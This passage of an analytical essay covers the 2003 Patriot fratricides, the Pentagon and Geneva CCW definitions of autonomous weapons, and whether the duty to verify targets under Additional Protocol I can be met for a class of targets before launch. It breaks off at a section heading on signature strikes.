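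NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as finding that the command centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that soldiers violated procedures in doing so, but gives no further detail. The Washington Post reported only that the centre ordered the launch. The accounts also disagree about blame, as Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. It may be impossible to settle what happened, because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had travelled with the unit.

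### Pulling the causes apart

The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors for the Tornado and did not rank them. One way to separate the causes is to ask what each change might have done on its own. The answers for the F/A-18 are less certain because the accounts conflict.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria fitted to Iraq's weapons | Might have excluded it | Little help, since Iraq was firing ballistic missiles |
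| A working friendly reply | Would have prevented the launch | No help if the track was false |
| Flight routes that avoided the batteries | Might have kept it out of danger | Might have left the interceptor nothing to find |
| Good contact with headquarters | Would probably have helped | Little help, since the command centre made the same mistake |
| More time before firing | The label would probably have changed | The crew could have checked the track's speed |
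| Training to question the label | Might have led the crew to wait | Might have prompted that check sooner |

A narrower description would therefore have helped the Tornado more than the F/A-18. More time, or a reason to doubt the label, could plausibly have helped in both cases.

### What the crew's approval added

In the Tornado case, engineers had written the description and the computer had tested the track against it. The crew faced one labelled track, so they could only confirm or refuse it, not choose among several. The Ministry said the crew decided to fire, but did not say which mode the battery was in.

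The crew had very little basis for refusing. A timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) places the IFF query after the classification. Yet the lack of a reply was also one of the features the computer used to classify missiles. If the computer had already used the missing reply, the crew's check repeated part of the computer's test and was bound to give the same result.

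A crew can correct a label only with information or judgement that the machine lacks. This battery was operating "autonomously", meaning separately from other units. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms or Iraq's weapons. The Ministry nevertheless called them "fully trained", but a British coroner found their training inadequate, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

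Crews did overrule the same kind of label when they had more time or had stopped trusting the system. Riggs, relying partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that the computer also labelled White's companion jet a ballistic missile on the display of another battery, about 100 miles to the south. That crew had more time, and despite orders to launch, its officers waited to examine the flight data. The jet survived. The next day the battery that had shot White down saw fifteen missile symbols at once and held its fire, because its officers no longer trusted the system.

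*Patriot Wars* is blunter about crews without such advantages, and calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, raises the same concern about short-range weapons that can detect and engage a target in about six seconds. It also argues that officials who blame "human error" overlook how the technology has shaped the operator's decision.

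That is a fair description of the Tornado crew's position, but people also misidentify aircraft when computers play little part. The same study recounts how an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people, after an operator reportedly mistook it for a cruise missile. It suggests that the weapon was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to have matched the software's profile of one. In that case, relying on the software's profile may have been safer than relying on a frightened crew's judgement.

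When a person can veto a machine's label, the veto's usefulness depends on what that person can find out in the time available. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a veto but almost no means of using it well. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's account is correct, the officer who set off the launch did not know he was approving anything.

### What changed afterwards

The British focused their recommendations on identification and airspace. They recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off, adding a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and improving coordination between flight planners and those who run operations. The Ministry published no recommendation to narrow the missile criteria, and neither the Defense Science Board nor Hawley reports that the US Army narrowed them.

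The US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people who could see more of the airspace, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Hawley thought the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war, and similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army added oversight to the firing process, and instructors began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But DOT&E's *Patriot*, the Pentagon testing office's assessment for 2013, found that training "remains inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in two earlier tests. The office was still asking the Army to test the Patriot among large numbers of different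 aircraft, and to flight-test it against an anti-radiation missile target. Four years later, Hawley reported that training had not become substantially longer, and that crews in tests still made the kinds of mistake seen in 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

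## Where the Pentagon and the Geneva talks draw the line between human and machine selection

Rules for weapons like the Patriot or the Harpy have to define when the machine, rather than a person, has selected the target. The US Department of Defense did this for its own forces in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Diplomats in Geneva worked from 2024 to 2026 on a description that many governments could accept, 128 of them according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

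Under both texts, the selection counts as human if people have chosen one particular target or a specific group of targets. Most of the difficulty lies in the second case, because in ordinary speech a "group" can be six tanks that a drone filmed this morning, all the tanks in a valley, or all tanks.

### The Pentagon's two definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This wording dates from January 2023, and Sari was still citing it in August 2026.

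Neither definition explains what makes a group specific. One workable test is whether a tank that drives up after launch would belong to the group. It would not belong to a convoy whose six vehicles an officer has counted and marked, because that list is closed. It would belong to "all tanks", so an operator who gives that order has only described a class.

"All the tanks in the valley" could specify particular tanks or a class of tanks. An officer who has watched eight tanks park there may be using the phrase to refer to those eight, as Donnellan's speaker uses "the book on the table" to refer to a certain book. An officer who has never seen the valley means whatever tanks are in it. But in both cases, a weapon that receives only the phrase will attack a ninth tank if one is there.

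The two definitions also differ in that "autonomous" describes what a weapon can do, while "semi-autonomous" describes what people intend it to do. A drone that could hunt for tanks by itself, but that its users intend to send only against tanks they have chosen, seems to fit both.

The operator's intention matters most for homing missiles that find their target after launch. In a 2025 paper that Sari quotes, the United States told the Geneva group that operators generally fire such a missile where they expect it to lock on to the target they have in mind. Sari notes that if the user widens the search so that the seeker may accept any member of a class, the missile begins to resemble an autonomous weapon.

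### Why Geneva kept changing its verbs

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with protocols on particular weapons such as landmines. An expert group, which decides by consensus, worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Sari traces the main changes:

| Draft | Description of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
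| August 2024 | It can "identify, select and engage a target", or support those tasks |
| November 2024 | It can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target |
| May 2025 | It can "select and engage" a target; the chair explains that selecting includes identifying |
| September 2025 | "Identify" returns, meaning to scan the surroundings and match what is there against a target profile |
| December 2025 | The definition of "identify" goes, but the verb stays; a person who sets the target's parameters does not take the weapon outside the description |
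| March 2026 | The weapon is outside if people choose the "specific target(s)" |
| June 2026 | The weapon is outside if people determine the "specific target or group of targets" |

Because the description joins its verbs with "and", a weapon falls outside it if a person performs any one of the functions. Sari finds five senses of "identify" in the debates: noticing that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, writing the profile beforehand, and classifying the thing in law as a military objective. People always write the profile, so if "identify" included writing it, no weapon would do all its own identifying, and even the Harpy might fall outside the description.

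The chair tried to prevent this in the December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS). Under a new sentence in the draft, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person wrote the class description. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers doubted this was enough. Human Rights Watch also worried that states could use "identify" to narrow the description.

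Some states also objected that "and" might exclude a weapon from the description if a person merely approved whatever the machine proposed, even if that person had as little basis for refusing as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Sari accepts the concern but does not think "or" would solve it, because a person who does all the identifying or all the selecting has in effect already chosen the target. Sari thinks it better to let "select" cover the whole process and then ask which parts people completed before launch.

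### A dispute over the word "specific"

The June exclusion could undo the December sentence. Pakistan explained why on 31 August, the first day of the final session, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Armed forces usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If an officer can determine a group as broad as "enemy tanks", then an officer who writes a target profile has also met the condition for excluding the weapon.

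The chair suggested "specific target or specific group of targets", to make clear that the group must be specific too. The chair avoided "group of specific targets", reasoning that the word "group" would be superfluous if every member had to be a specific target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for "group of specific targets" because it feared that governments would otherwise read a group as a category, such as tanks in general. Switzerland gave the example of all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Russia accepted the chair's wording and opposed the alternative. Pakistan said it could accept the chair's version if the record showed that characteristics alone do not make a group specific.

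A loitering munition might search for one specific target for hours or days, while the circumstances its operators knew at launch changed. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

The chair presented the paragraph on 4 September, before its adoption, and explained it for the record, according to the United Nations transcript. The exclusion still referred to a "specific group of targets". The chair said this meant a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation they had identified. If the weapon decides which objects to attack within a category, the category is not a specific group and the description still covers the weapon. The chair did not mention Brazil's point about time.

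Pakistan had secured the reading it asked for, but through a statement by the chair rather than the ICRC's change to the wording. A government that prefers the looser reading could still argue that "the tanks in this valley" are a "specific group". It is uncertain how much the chair's explanation would count against that argument.

### Four orders under both texts

To compare the texts, imagine four weapons, each built to carry out one of the following orders and nothing else.

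| Order | Pentagon directive | Geneva text, as the chair explained it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hit the tank beside the mill, the one on this screen" | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| "Hit the six tanks in the column we filmed this morning" | Semi-autonomous | Outside |
| "Hit all the tanks in the valley" | Unclear | Inside, unless people have already identified those tanks |
| "Hit any enemy tank within range" | Autonomous | Inside |

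The directive and the Geneva text may treat the valley case differently. Under the directive, one lawyer could argue that the valley's boundaries make the tanks a specific group, while another could answer that the operator has selected a place and a type of target but no particular tanks. In Geneva on 31 August, the US delegation wanted to read "a set of potential targets" as including the criteria for deciding what counts as a target. The Geneva text still covers a weapon when a person determines such a set, so this comment favours the second lawyer. But it concerned the Geneva wording, and the Pentagon need not read its own directive the same way.

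A single drone might carry out all four orders in place of the four weapons. Because it "can select" targets, the directive's first definition covers it even when an operator sends it after the tank beside the mill. But one could argue that it is semi-autonomous on this mission, because the army intends it to attack only that tank. The directive's definitions do not settle which classification applies.

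The Geneva exclusion depends on what people determine when they plan, decide on or carry out an attack. The drone would therefore fall outside the description under the first two orders and inside it under "any enemy tank within range". The chair's explanation complicates this, because the chair also stressed that what matters is what a system can do. But if capability alone settled the question, the exclusion would be pointless, since a weapon that cannot select for itself is outside the description anyway. It makes more sense to read the text as covering the same drone under some orders and not others. An inspector who examined the drone in a hangar could then learn what it can do, but would need the order to know whether the description covered a particular attack.

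### Wide and narrow

States that wanted a wide description argued that it does not ban or permit anything. Pakistan pointed out that the prohibitions and regulations come in other paragraphs, so a weapon that fits the description may still be lawful. A narrow description, it argued, could permanently exclude weapons of real concern from those rules. Its main example was a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period and chooses its own engagements. France supported a broad, technologically neutral description for a similar reason, and wanted it to last as weapons change.

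Delegations that wanted a narrower description mainly feared that it would cover weapons that armies already use lawfully. In March 2026, according to Sari, some delegations cited fire-and-forget and homing missiles as examples. China asked the group to delete the sentence that says a weapon can still fit the description when people determine its potential targets, because the sentence might cover missiles whose use involves human intervention. China also warned that too wide a scope would hinder future technology, though it saw a risk of loopholes if the scope was too narrow. India worried about civilian research, since the description mentions "technological components" that often have more peaceful uses than military ones.

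Pakistan's argument reassures only a government that expects the later paragraphs to impose mild restrictions. A state with thousands of homing missiles has some reason for caution, because any future prohibition would probably start from the agreed description. But deleting the sentence, as China proposed, would have weakened the description considerably, because a state could then claim that writing a target profile was human selection. The exclusion already protects a missile that its crew fires at a specific target, so deletion wasn't needed for that purpose.

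States also tried to narrow the description by what the weapon does to its target. Russia, the United States and India wanted it to mention lethal force or death, and Russia argued that a weapon which damages only infrastructure is outside the group's mandate. China wanted to cover only systems designed to kill people. Such wordings could exclude a weapon that hunts for empty vehicles or unmanned radars, no matter how much of the target selection it does. Switzerland preferred to keep a separate clause under which a weapon is not excluded just because someone can use it without killing. On the last day, the chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted wordings based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

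### What the Review Conference decided

The expert group adopted its report by consensus and sent it to the Seventh Review Conference, where CCW members would decide what to do next. The group recommended that the conference endorse its text, called a "set of elements of an instrument", and agree how the work should continue. The word "instrument" left open whether the result would be a treaty.

A week later, states disagreed sharply about the next step, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it called the agreed elements a solid basis and wanted to start negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

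The conference ended on Saturday, 21 November 2026, with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the states arrived at that phrase. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft had been reduced to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

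Løvold clearly favours a treaty and pieced together part of this account from closed meetings and corridor talk. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome, with American and Russian opposition leaving open whether future measures would be legally binding. The description of an autonomous weapon is not final either, because one of its clauses allows states to modify it later and to add or remove whole types of weapon.

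## The duty to verify a target: can it be met for a whole class in advance?

Anyone who launches a weapon already has a legal duty to check what it will hit, whatever happens to the Geneva text. The duty comes from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It is also part of customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, that they are not civilian or specially protected, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids attacking them.

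An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank normally contributes by its nature, while a hotel contributes by its use and only while troops are staying there.

"Feasible" means practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military concerns, such as the risk to scouts. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Britain objected to a draft saying that attackers "shall ensure" correct identification, because it implied an absolute duty that nobody could always meet. An attacker who does everything feasible and still makes a mistake has therefore not broken this rule.

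The treaty does not specify how sure an attacker must be, and Sari finds that national manuals differ. Norway's manual requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". In the invented example of launchers and lorries, 49% of matches in the busy district were launchers, compared with 90% in the quiet one. With the same weapon and profile, a match alone would narrowly fail the Norwegian test in the busy district but might pass the French test in the quiet one.

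### From a set of targets to one object

NATO forces that plan an attack in advance carry out this duty in stages. Sari describes the stages as filters, each of which removes some of the possible targets. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, gives a similar account. In simplified form, the sequence is:

1. NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or military supplies.
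2. Analysts look for objects that belong to those sets and compile a folder on each, with advice from lawyers.
3. Specialists check whether the intelligence in the folder is accurate, recent and from credible sources.
4. A validation review decides whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack.
5. Staff rank the validated targets, match weapons to them and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander approves a final list.
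6. Just before the attack, the crew obtains "positive identification", by sight or with electronic equipment, to confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

Until the last step, everyone works from a description of the target in a folder. Even an excellent description can be out of date, because days or weeks can pass between validation and attack. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved elsewhere.

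When a target turns up unexpectedly, NATO forces do the same work in much less time, often within a single team. Roorda distinguishes a specific target that staff have already developed ("enemy vehicle X at location Y") from a member of a set that they have selected only as a whole ("enemy vehicles of a certain type"). Forces that come across a member of such a set have to collect more information about it before they can nominate it for attack, so approving the set does not approve an attack on everything in it.

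### Why the duty follows the object

From this process, Sari concludes that selecting a target is a chain of choices, and that even an autonomous weapon makes only some of them, mostly near the end. Verification is also spread along the chain, and Sari divides it into four parts:

- Gathering information about the object and its surroundings.
- Assessing how reliable that information is.
- Legal characterization, which means deciding whether the facts make the object a military objective.
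- Individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that the other three parts were about.

Sari's central claim is that the duty applies to the particular object that will be struck. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked". Someone who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives may still not know whether an object on camera is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have also judged attacks object by object. When the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal tried a commander, Pavle Strugar, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not think it enough to assert that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

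The duty to verify a target also lasts until the strike. Danish and Norwegian manuals state that attackers must keep reassessing an object or person even after it is on an approved list.

Sari's argument then takes three steps:

1. The duty is complete only when someone or something has verified the particular object that the weapon will strike.
2. When people launch a weapon that finds its own target, nobody yet knows which object that will be.
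3. They therefore cannot complete the duty at launch.

Sari concludes from this that the weapon may perform the parts of the duty that remain after launch, if it can do so well enough. One could instead conclude that all such weapons are unlawful.

The court cases only partly support the first step. They concern attacks by people using ordinary weapons, and they show that a strike is not lawful merely because the target is of a lawful type or in a suspicious neighbourhood. But the judges had no reason to consider whether a commander could verify every object that a weapon might select, without knowing which one it would be.

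### What people do before launch and what the weapon does after

The division of work depends on the weapon. Sari compares a planned NATO attack with two simplified models, one based on the Harpy, which looks for radar signals, and one on the SPICE-250, which has learned to recognise targets by camera. For the second model, Sari imagines sending the munition to find mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. (In its standard use, the pilot allocates a target to it.)

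| Part of the duty | Planned NATO attack | Harpy model | Learned-recognition model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Analysts and crew | People compile the signal library; the drone detects signals | People build the target profiles; the munition searches the area |
| Assessing reliability | Specialists check the intelligence | People set the required confidence; the drone tests each signal | People set the required confidence; the munition tests each object |
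| Legal characterization | People, for each target | People, for the category | People, for each category |
| Individuation | Crew, by positive identification | Drone | Munition, which also tracks the object until impact |

In both models, people complete the legal characterization beforehand and the machine picks out the individual target. Sari considers the Harpy's share of this work modest, partly because the drone attacks as soon as it recognises a radar and does not have to track it. The learned munition has a larger share because it relies on proxy features, may have to choose among several matches, and has to track the chosen vehicle as it moves. If it kept adjusting its profiles by itself, it would also change the class that people had approved.

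This division probably puts too much of the legal work before launch. People can decide beforehand that air-defence radars are generally military objectives, but the legal definition also requires a definite military advantage at the time of the attack. Suppose a radar crew has surrendered but left the set switched on. The signal still matches the library, but destroying the radar may no longer offer any advantage. One of Sari's own footnotes cites the lawyer Kalshoven for the point that commanders cannot rely exclusively on abstract categories. Some legal characterization therefore has to be done for the particular object at the time of the attack, and the Harpy cannot do it.

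The reliability of a match also depends on information the machine may not have, such as how many lorries there are for each launcher. People have to supply that information when they choose the area and set the required confidence.

### Weighing civilian harm without knowing the target

An attack on a lawful military objective can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. To make this comparison, someone has to know what the target is, where it is and what is next to it.

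Suppose an enemy radar is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are in open country, and one is beside a clinic with 20 people inside. On average, a strike would endanger two people, and a commander might accept that risk to destroy a radar. But the actual strike would endanger either nobody or 20 people, and a commander who considers only the average would not separately decide whether to strike beside the clinic, which is the case that most needs a decision.

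Sari argues that the rule does not even apply until the weapon has chosen an actual target, so nobody can finish the weighing before launch. The same goes for the duty to minimise civilian harm and, where several targets would give a similar advantage, for the duty to pick the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Sari sees three ways to comply:

- The weapon sends what it has found to a person, who does the weighing. This slows the attack.
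- The weapon does the weighing itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the value judgments it requires.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This requires less sophisticated software, but the weapon would be much less useful, and it could hardly avoid every risk to civilian property.

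None of these options works for a Harpy that attacks without human approval and senses only radio signals, because it cannot detect the clinic beside the antenna. Its users would have to remove the tenth site from the patrol area before launch or choose another weapon. When a weapon has so little information about its surroundings, its users can only make the assessment in advance, even if Sari is right that the law also requires a later one.

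### The Red Cross position and Sari's reply

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* focuses on the legal assessments that people must make before activating an autonomous weapon, since the weapon needs no human intervention afterwards. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision.

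The paper treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. It compares this with the rules on landmines, some of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore make sure that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active, and must allow for any relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable.

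That standard is so demanding that it works only under tight limits, and the ICRC wants a treaty to impose them:

- A weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature. The signature of a military submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks like one in which a family is fleeing.
- Users must limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and keep to situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent.
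- People must be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Where this is impossible, it must destroy or disable itself.

The organisation would also prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that the limit on types of target reflects what armed forces mostly do already, since they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships.

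The lorry example shows how strict this is. The ICRC would consider sending a weapon after military vehicles an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. With the original profile, the weapon would accept about two lorries even in the quiet district, so nobody could send it there. With the strict profile, it would accept at least one lorry in nearly one in five searches. Lawyers could argue about whether that rate makes the attack indiscriminate, but whoever sent the weapon could hardly claim to have made sure that every possible strike was lawful.

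One of Sari's two main objections is that the boundary between technical tasks and legal decisions is unclear. A machine that collects sensor data and matches it to a profile with a set level of confidence is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, both of which Article 57 requires.

The more important objection is that at activation there is no particular object to classify, so nobody can complete the duty then. If only people may complete it, no weapon that finds its own target can comply. Some scholars accept that conclusion, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that automated systems cannot exercise the discretion the law requires. But neither the ICRC nor most states consider all autonomous weapons unlawful. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should drop the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

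There may be another way out. To check that everything in a room is made of wood, nobody needs to know which object a visitor will pick up. Similarly, a commander who knows that every ship in a closed stretch of sea is an enemy warship can verify that whatever the weapon strikes there will be one. In the notation of the first section, the commander has verified that

for every x in T ∩ C, x is a military objective

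where T ∩ C contains the things that the weapon's test would accept and that are within its reach. This covers the whole class without singling out a member, and it is arguably what the ICRC means by assessing all possible strikes.

The method works only as long as nothing new enters the area and nothing in it changes status. A ferry could stray into the closed waters, or a damaged warship could surrender. The ICRC says that instructions given before an attack are not enough, because attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. This is why it demands supervision. Both sides therefore accept that some checking may still be needed after launch, but they disagree over whether a machine may do it alone.

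### Does Article 57 require a person to do the checking?

Several lawyers read Article 57 as leaving open how precautions are taken. Sari cites William Boothby, who calls the provision "agnostic" about whether a human takes them. Marco Sassòli argues that the rules address people, but those people may be far from the attack in time and place. In his view, they must define the parameters for the machine's attack and ensure the machine has the information to apply them.

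Sari adds that the French version of the treaty uses "ceux qui" for "those who", which does not have to mean natural persons. This is weak support for the conclusion, as the drafters in the 1970s were hardly thinking of software. The argument that a person can meet a duty with the help of a tool seems more persuasive. A pharmacist who must check prescriptions for dangerous combinations may use a program, and is still responsible if it misses one. By itself, the phrase "those who plan or decide" shows who is responsible for the check, but not that they must perform every part of it.

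The Protocol also requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt. Another lawyer, Damian Copeland, argues that only people can doubt in the rule's sense. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what to do when the evidence is too weak, and that a machine can comply by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level.

This reply works better for some doubts than for others. A low score can indicate that an object looks only a little like a launcher. But a lorry carrying long pipes might get a high score, and a report that refugees have started using the road would not change the score, although it should make a commander hesitate. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports that most experts at a 2022 SIPRI workshop in Stockholm thought engineers might be able to code doubt into a weapon, but that the code should be an additional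 safeguard and should not replace a person's evaluation.

The 27 experts broadly agreed that people may rely on machines for parts of these decisions, though not without limit. Those who wanted limits gave four reasons:

- Some of the rules address people.
- Nobody can hold a machine accountable.
- Some judgments depend on context in ways that technical indicators cannot capture.
- Unlimited reliance would offend the principles of humanity and the public conscience, to which the law of war also appeals.

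The United States and Britain take the more permissive view that people can exercise judgment well before the strike if the technology and circumstances permit. Bruun and colleagues point out that supporters of this view still have to explain how far in advance that can be. If the enemy crosses a bridge at noon, a judgment made that morning about the value of destroying it may no longer hold in the afternoon.

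Sari also limits what attackers may do. Because they must do everything feasible to verify a target, they must, other things being equal, involve people in the checking wherever this is feasible and people would do it with more confidence than the machine. But if the military disadvantage of waiting for a person far outweighed the added protection, Sari would let a sufficiently capable machine do all four parts. In 2016 Boothby expected that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous attacks could comply with the law only in unusual battle spaces without civilians. His practical advice at the time was close to the ICRC's, but it rested on a forecast about technology, which can go out of date.

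### Control through the whole organisation

Roorda thinks that the debate pays too much attention to the weapon. No rule in the law of war requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a shell cannot do so. The effect of a human decision to use a particular weapon at a particular place and time must comply with the law. Roorda argues that weapons that find their own targets can be lawful in many situations if people follow steps like NATO's and decide when and how to use the weapon. According to Sari, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof similarly describes compliance with the targeting rules as "typically shared or distributed" among many people.

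The staff who choose the area, time and weapon can prevent far more wrong strikes than an operator with a few seconds to press a button. For example, they could confine a search for launchers to the quiet district, or assign it to a manned aircraft instead.

NATO's process is reassuring partly because, in the last step, a crew compares an actual object with the target folder. If the weapon finds its own target, people do all the earlier work but the machine makes that comparison. The people's work may be extensive and still concern only the class of target. Sari also relays Ekelhof's warning that even positive identification can rest on a single source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target, so following the procedure does not guarantee compliance with the law.

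Shared control also depends on information reaching whoever needs it. Many people had some control over whether the Patriot battery fired on the Tornado, but the crew with the final veto knew too little to use it well.

### "A specific military objective": one tank or all tanks?

A separate rule, Article 51(4), forbids attacks that are not "directed at a specific military objective", along with weapons that cannot be directed at one. Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. On that reading, the rule creates a problem for a weapon launched against any tank it can find.

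Bruun and colleagues report that the Stockholm experts agreed that an objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", but disagreed about how broad it can be. Some thought it could be a class of objectives or a specific target group, so a weapon could lawfully attack any tank within the class it was programmed for. Others pointed to Article 51(5)(a), which prohibits treating several separate military objectives as one. On their reading, programming a weapon to attack several distinct targets on one mission might be unlawful.

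The second argument seems to rest on too broad a reading of Article 51(5)(a). That provision concerns the bombardment of towns, villages and similar areas, where an attacker might treat three barracks and everything between them as one large target. An attacker who uses a weapon that finds three tanks in a desert and strikes each separately isn't doing this. In a town, the provision would matter if the attacker treated the whole area as the target, rather than the individual tanks.

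On the class reading, "enemy tanks" is specific enough, but then it isn't clear why "enemy vehicles" or "enemy equipment" should not be, and "specific" would exclude very little. A compromise would be to require each strike to be directed at one identified tank but let the machine identify it. The United States has argued for something similar, that a commander may use a weapon to engage "specific targets" that the commander did not know about when activating it. This makes each target specific, but the ICRC would still object that a person has to judge whether attacking it is lawful.

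The Geneva negotiators argued over the same word to decide which weapons count as autonomous, whereas Article 51 determines which attacks are lawful. If the class reading or the compromise is right, a weapon that chooses freely among all the tanks in an area can fit the Geneva description and still carry out a lawful attack.

### Which disputes a perfect machine would end

Bruun and colleagues found that states often do not make clear whether the limits they propose come from the law or from the shortcomings of current technology. A delegate who says a machine cannot assess proportionality may mean that the law reserves this task for people, or that no existing program does it well enough. One way to separate the two is to ask what people would still disagree about if a machine never misread its surroundings.

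| Question | With a machine that never misreads its surroundings | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Can a weapon tell a launcher from a lorry? | Settled | Machines |
| Can a weapon detect people near its target? | Settled | Machines |
| How sure must an attacker be? | Hardly matters | Law, but only because people and machines make mistakes |
| When is civilian harm "excessive"? | Partly open, because it needs a value judgment as well as a count | Both |
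| May a machine complete the legal assessment? | Open | Law |
| Does an attack begin at launch, or when the weapon picks a target? | Open | Law |
| Can a class be a "specific military objective"? | Open | Law |

The ICRC's rule that people must determine lawfulness would apply even to a perfect machine. But its recommendation to attack only objects that are military by nature rests largely on what a general target profile can capture, so better recognition could weaken the case for it. Bruun and colleagues report that some states and experts acknowledge that machines might come to match or surpass people at recognising targets.

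Sari also limits delegation to machines that can verify a target to the standard the law requires. A commander would need evidence that the weapon can do this where it will be used. The ICRC points out that a weapon needs a new legal review if learning changes how it selects or engages targets, so a test result from before the change may no longer apply.

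## Signature strikes and Lavender: choosing people by pattern

A tank is a military objective because of what it is, and a camera can record its shape. But a member of an armed group may look and dress like everyone else, so armed forces that want to attack members without knowing who they are have to infer membership from behaviour, such as where people go, whom they phone and what they carry.

Around 2010, the United States used drones to attack people chosen by pattern. In a "signature strike", operators attacked unidentified people whose behaviour or characteristics fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. In a "personality strike", they attacked someone they had identified. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller said in a lecture that signature strikes made up the overwhelming majority of American drone attacks, according to the UCLA International Institute (2013).

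Heller's *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012) collects some figures. Reuters reported that of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010, only 8% were leaders or organisers whose identities the attackers could have known beforehand. An American official claimed in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. The official's claim supports the use of signature strikes, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of other people killed.

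The way officials counted the dead would have hidden many errors anyway. The New York Times, quoted in Heller's *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, a civilian man killed by mistake counts as a success unless somebody investigates him. This was a rule for counting casualties, and operators may have used stricter ones to choose targets.

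### Which patterns are enough in law

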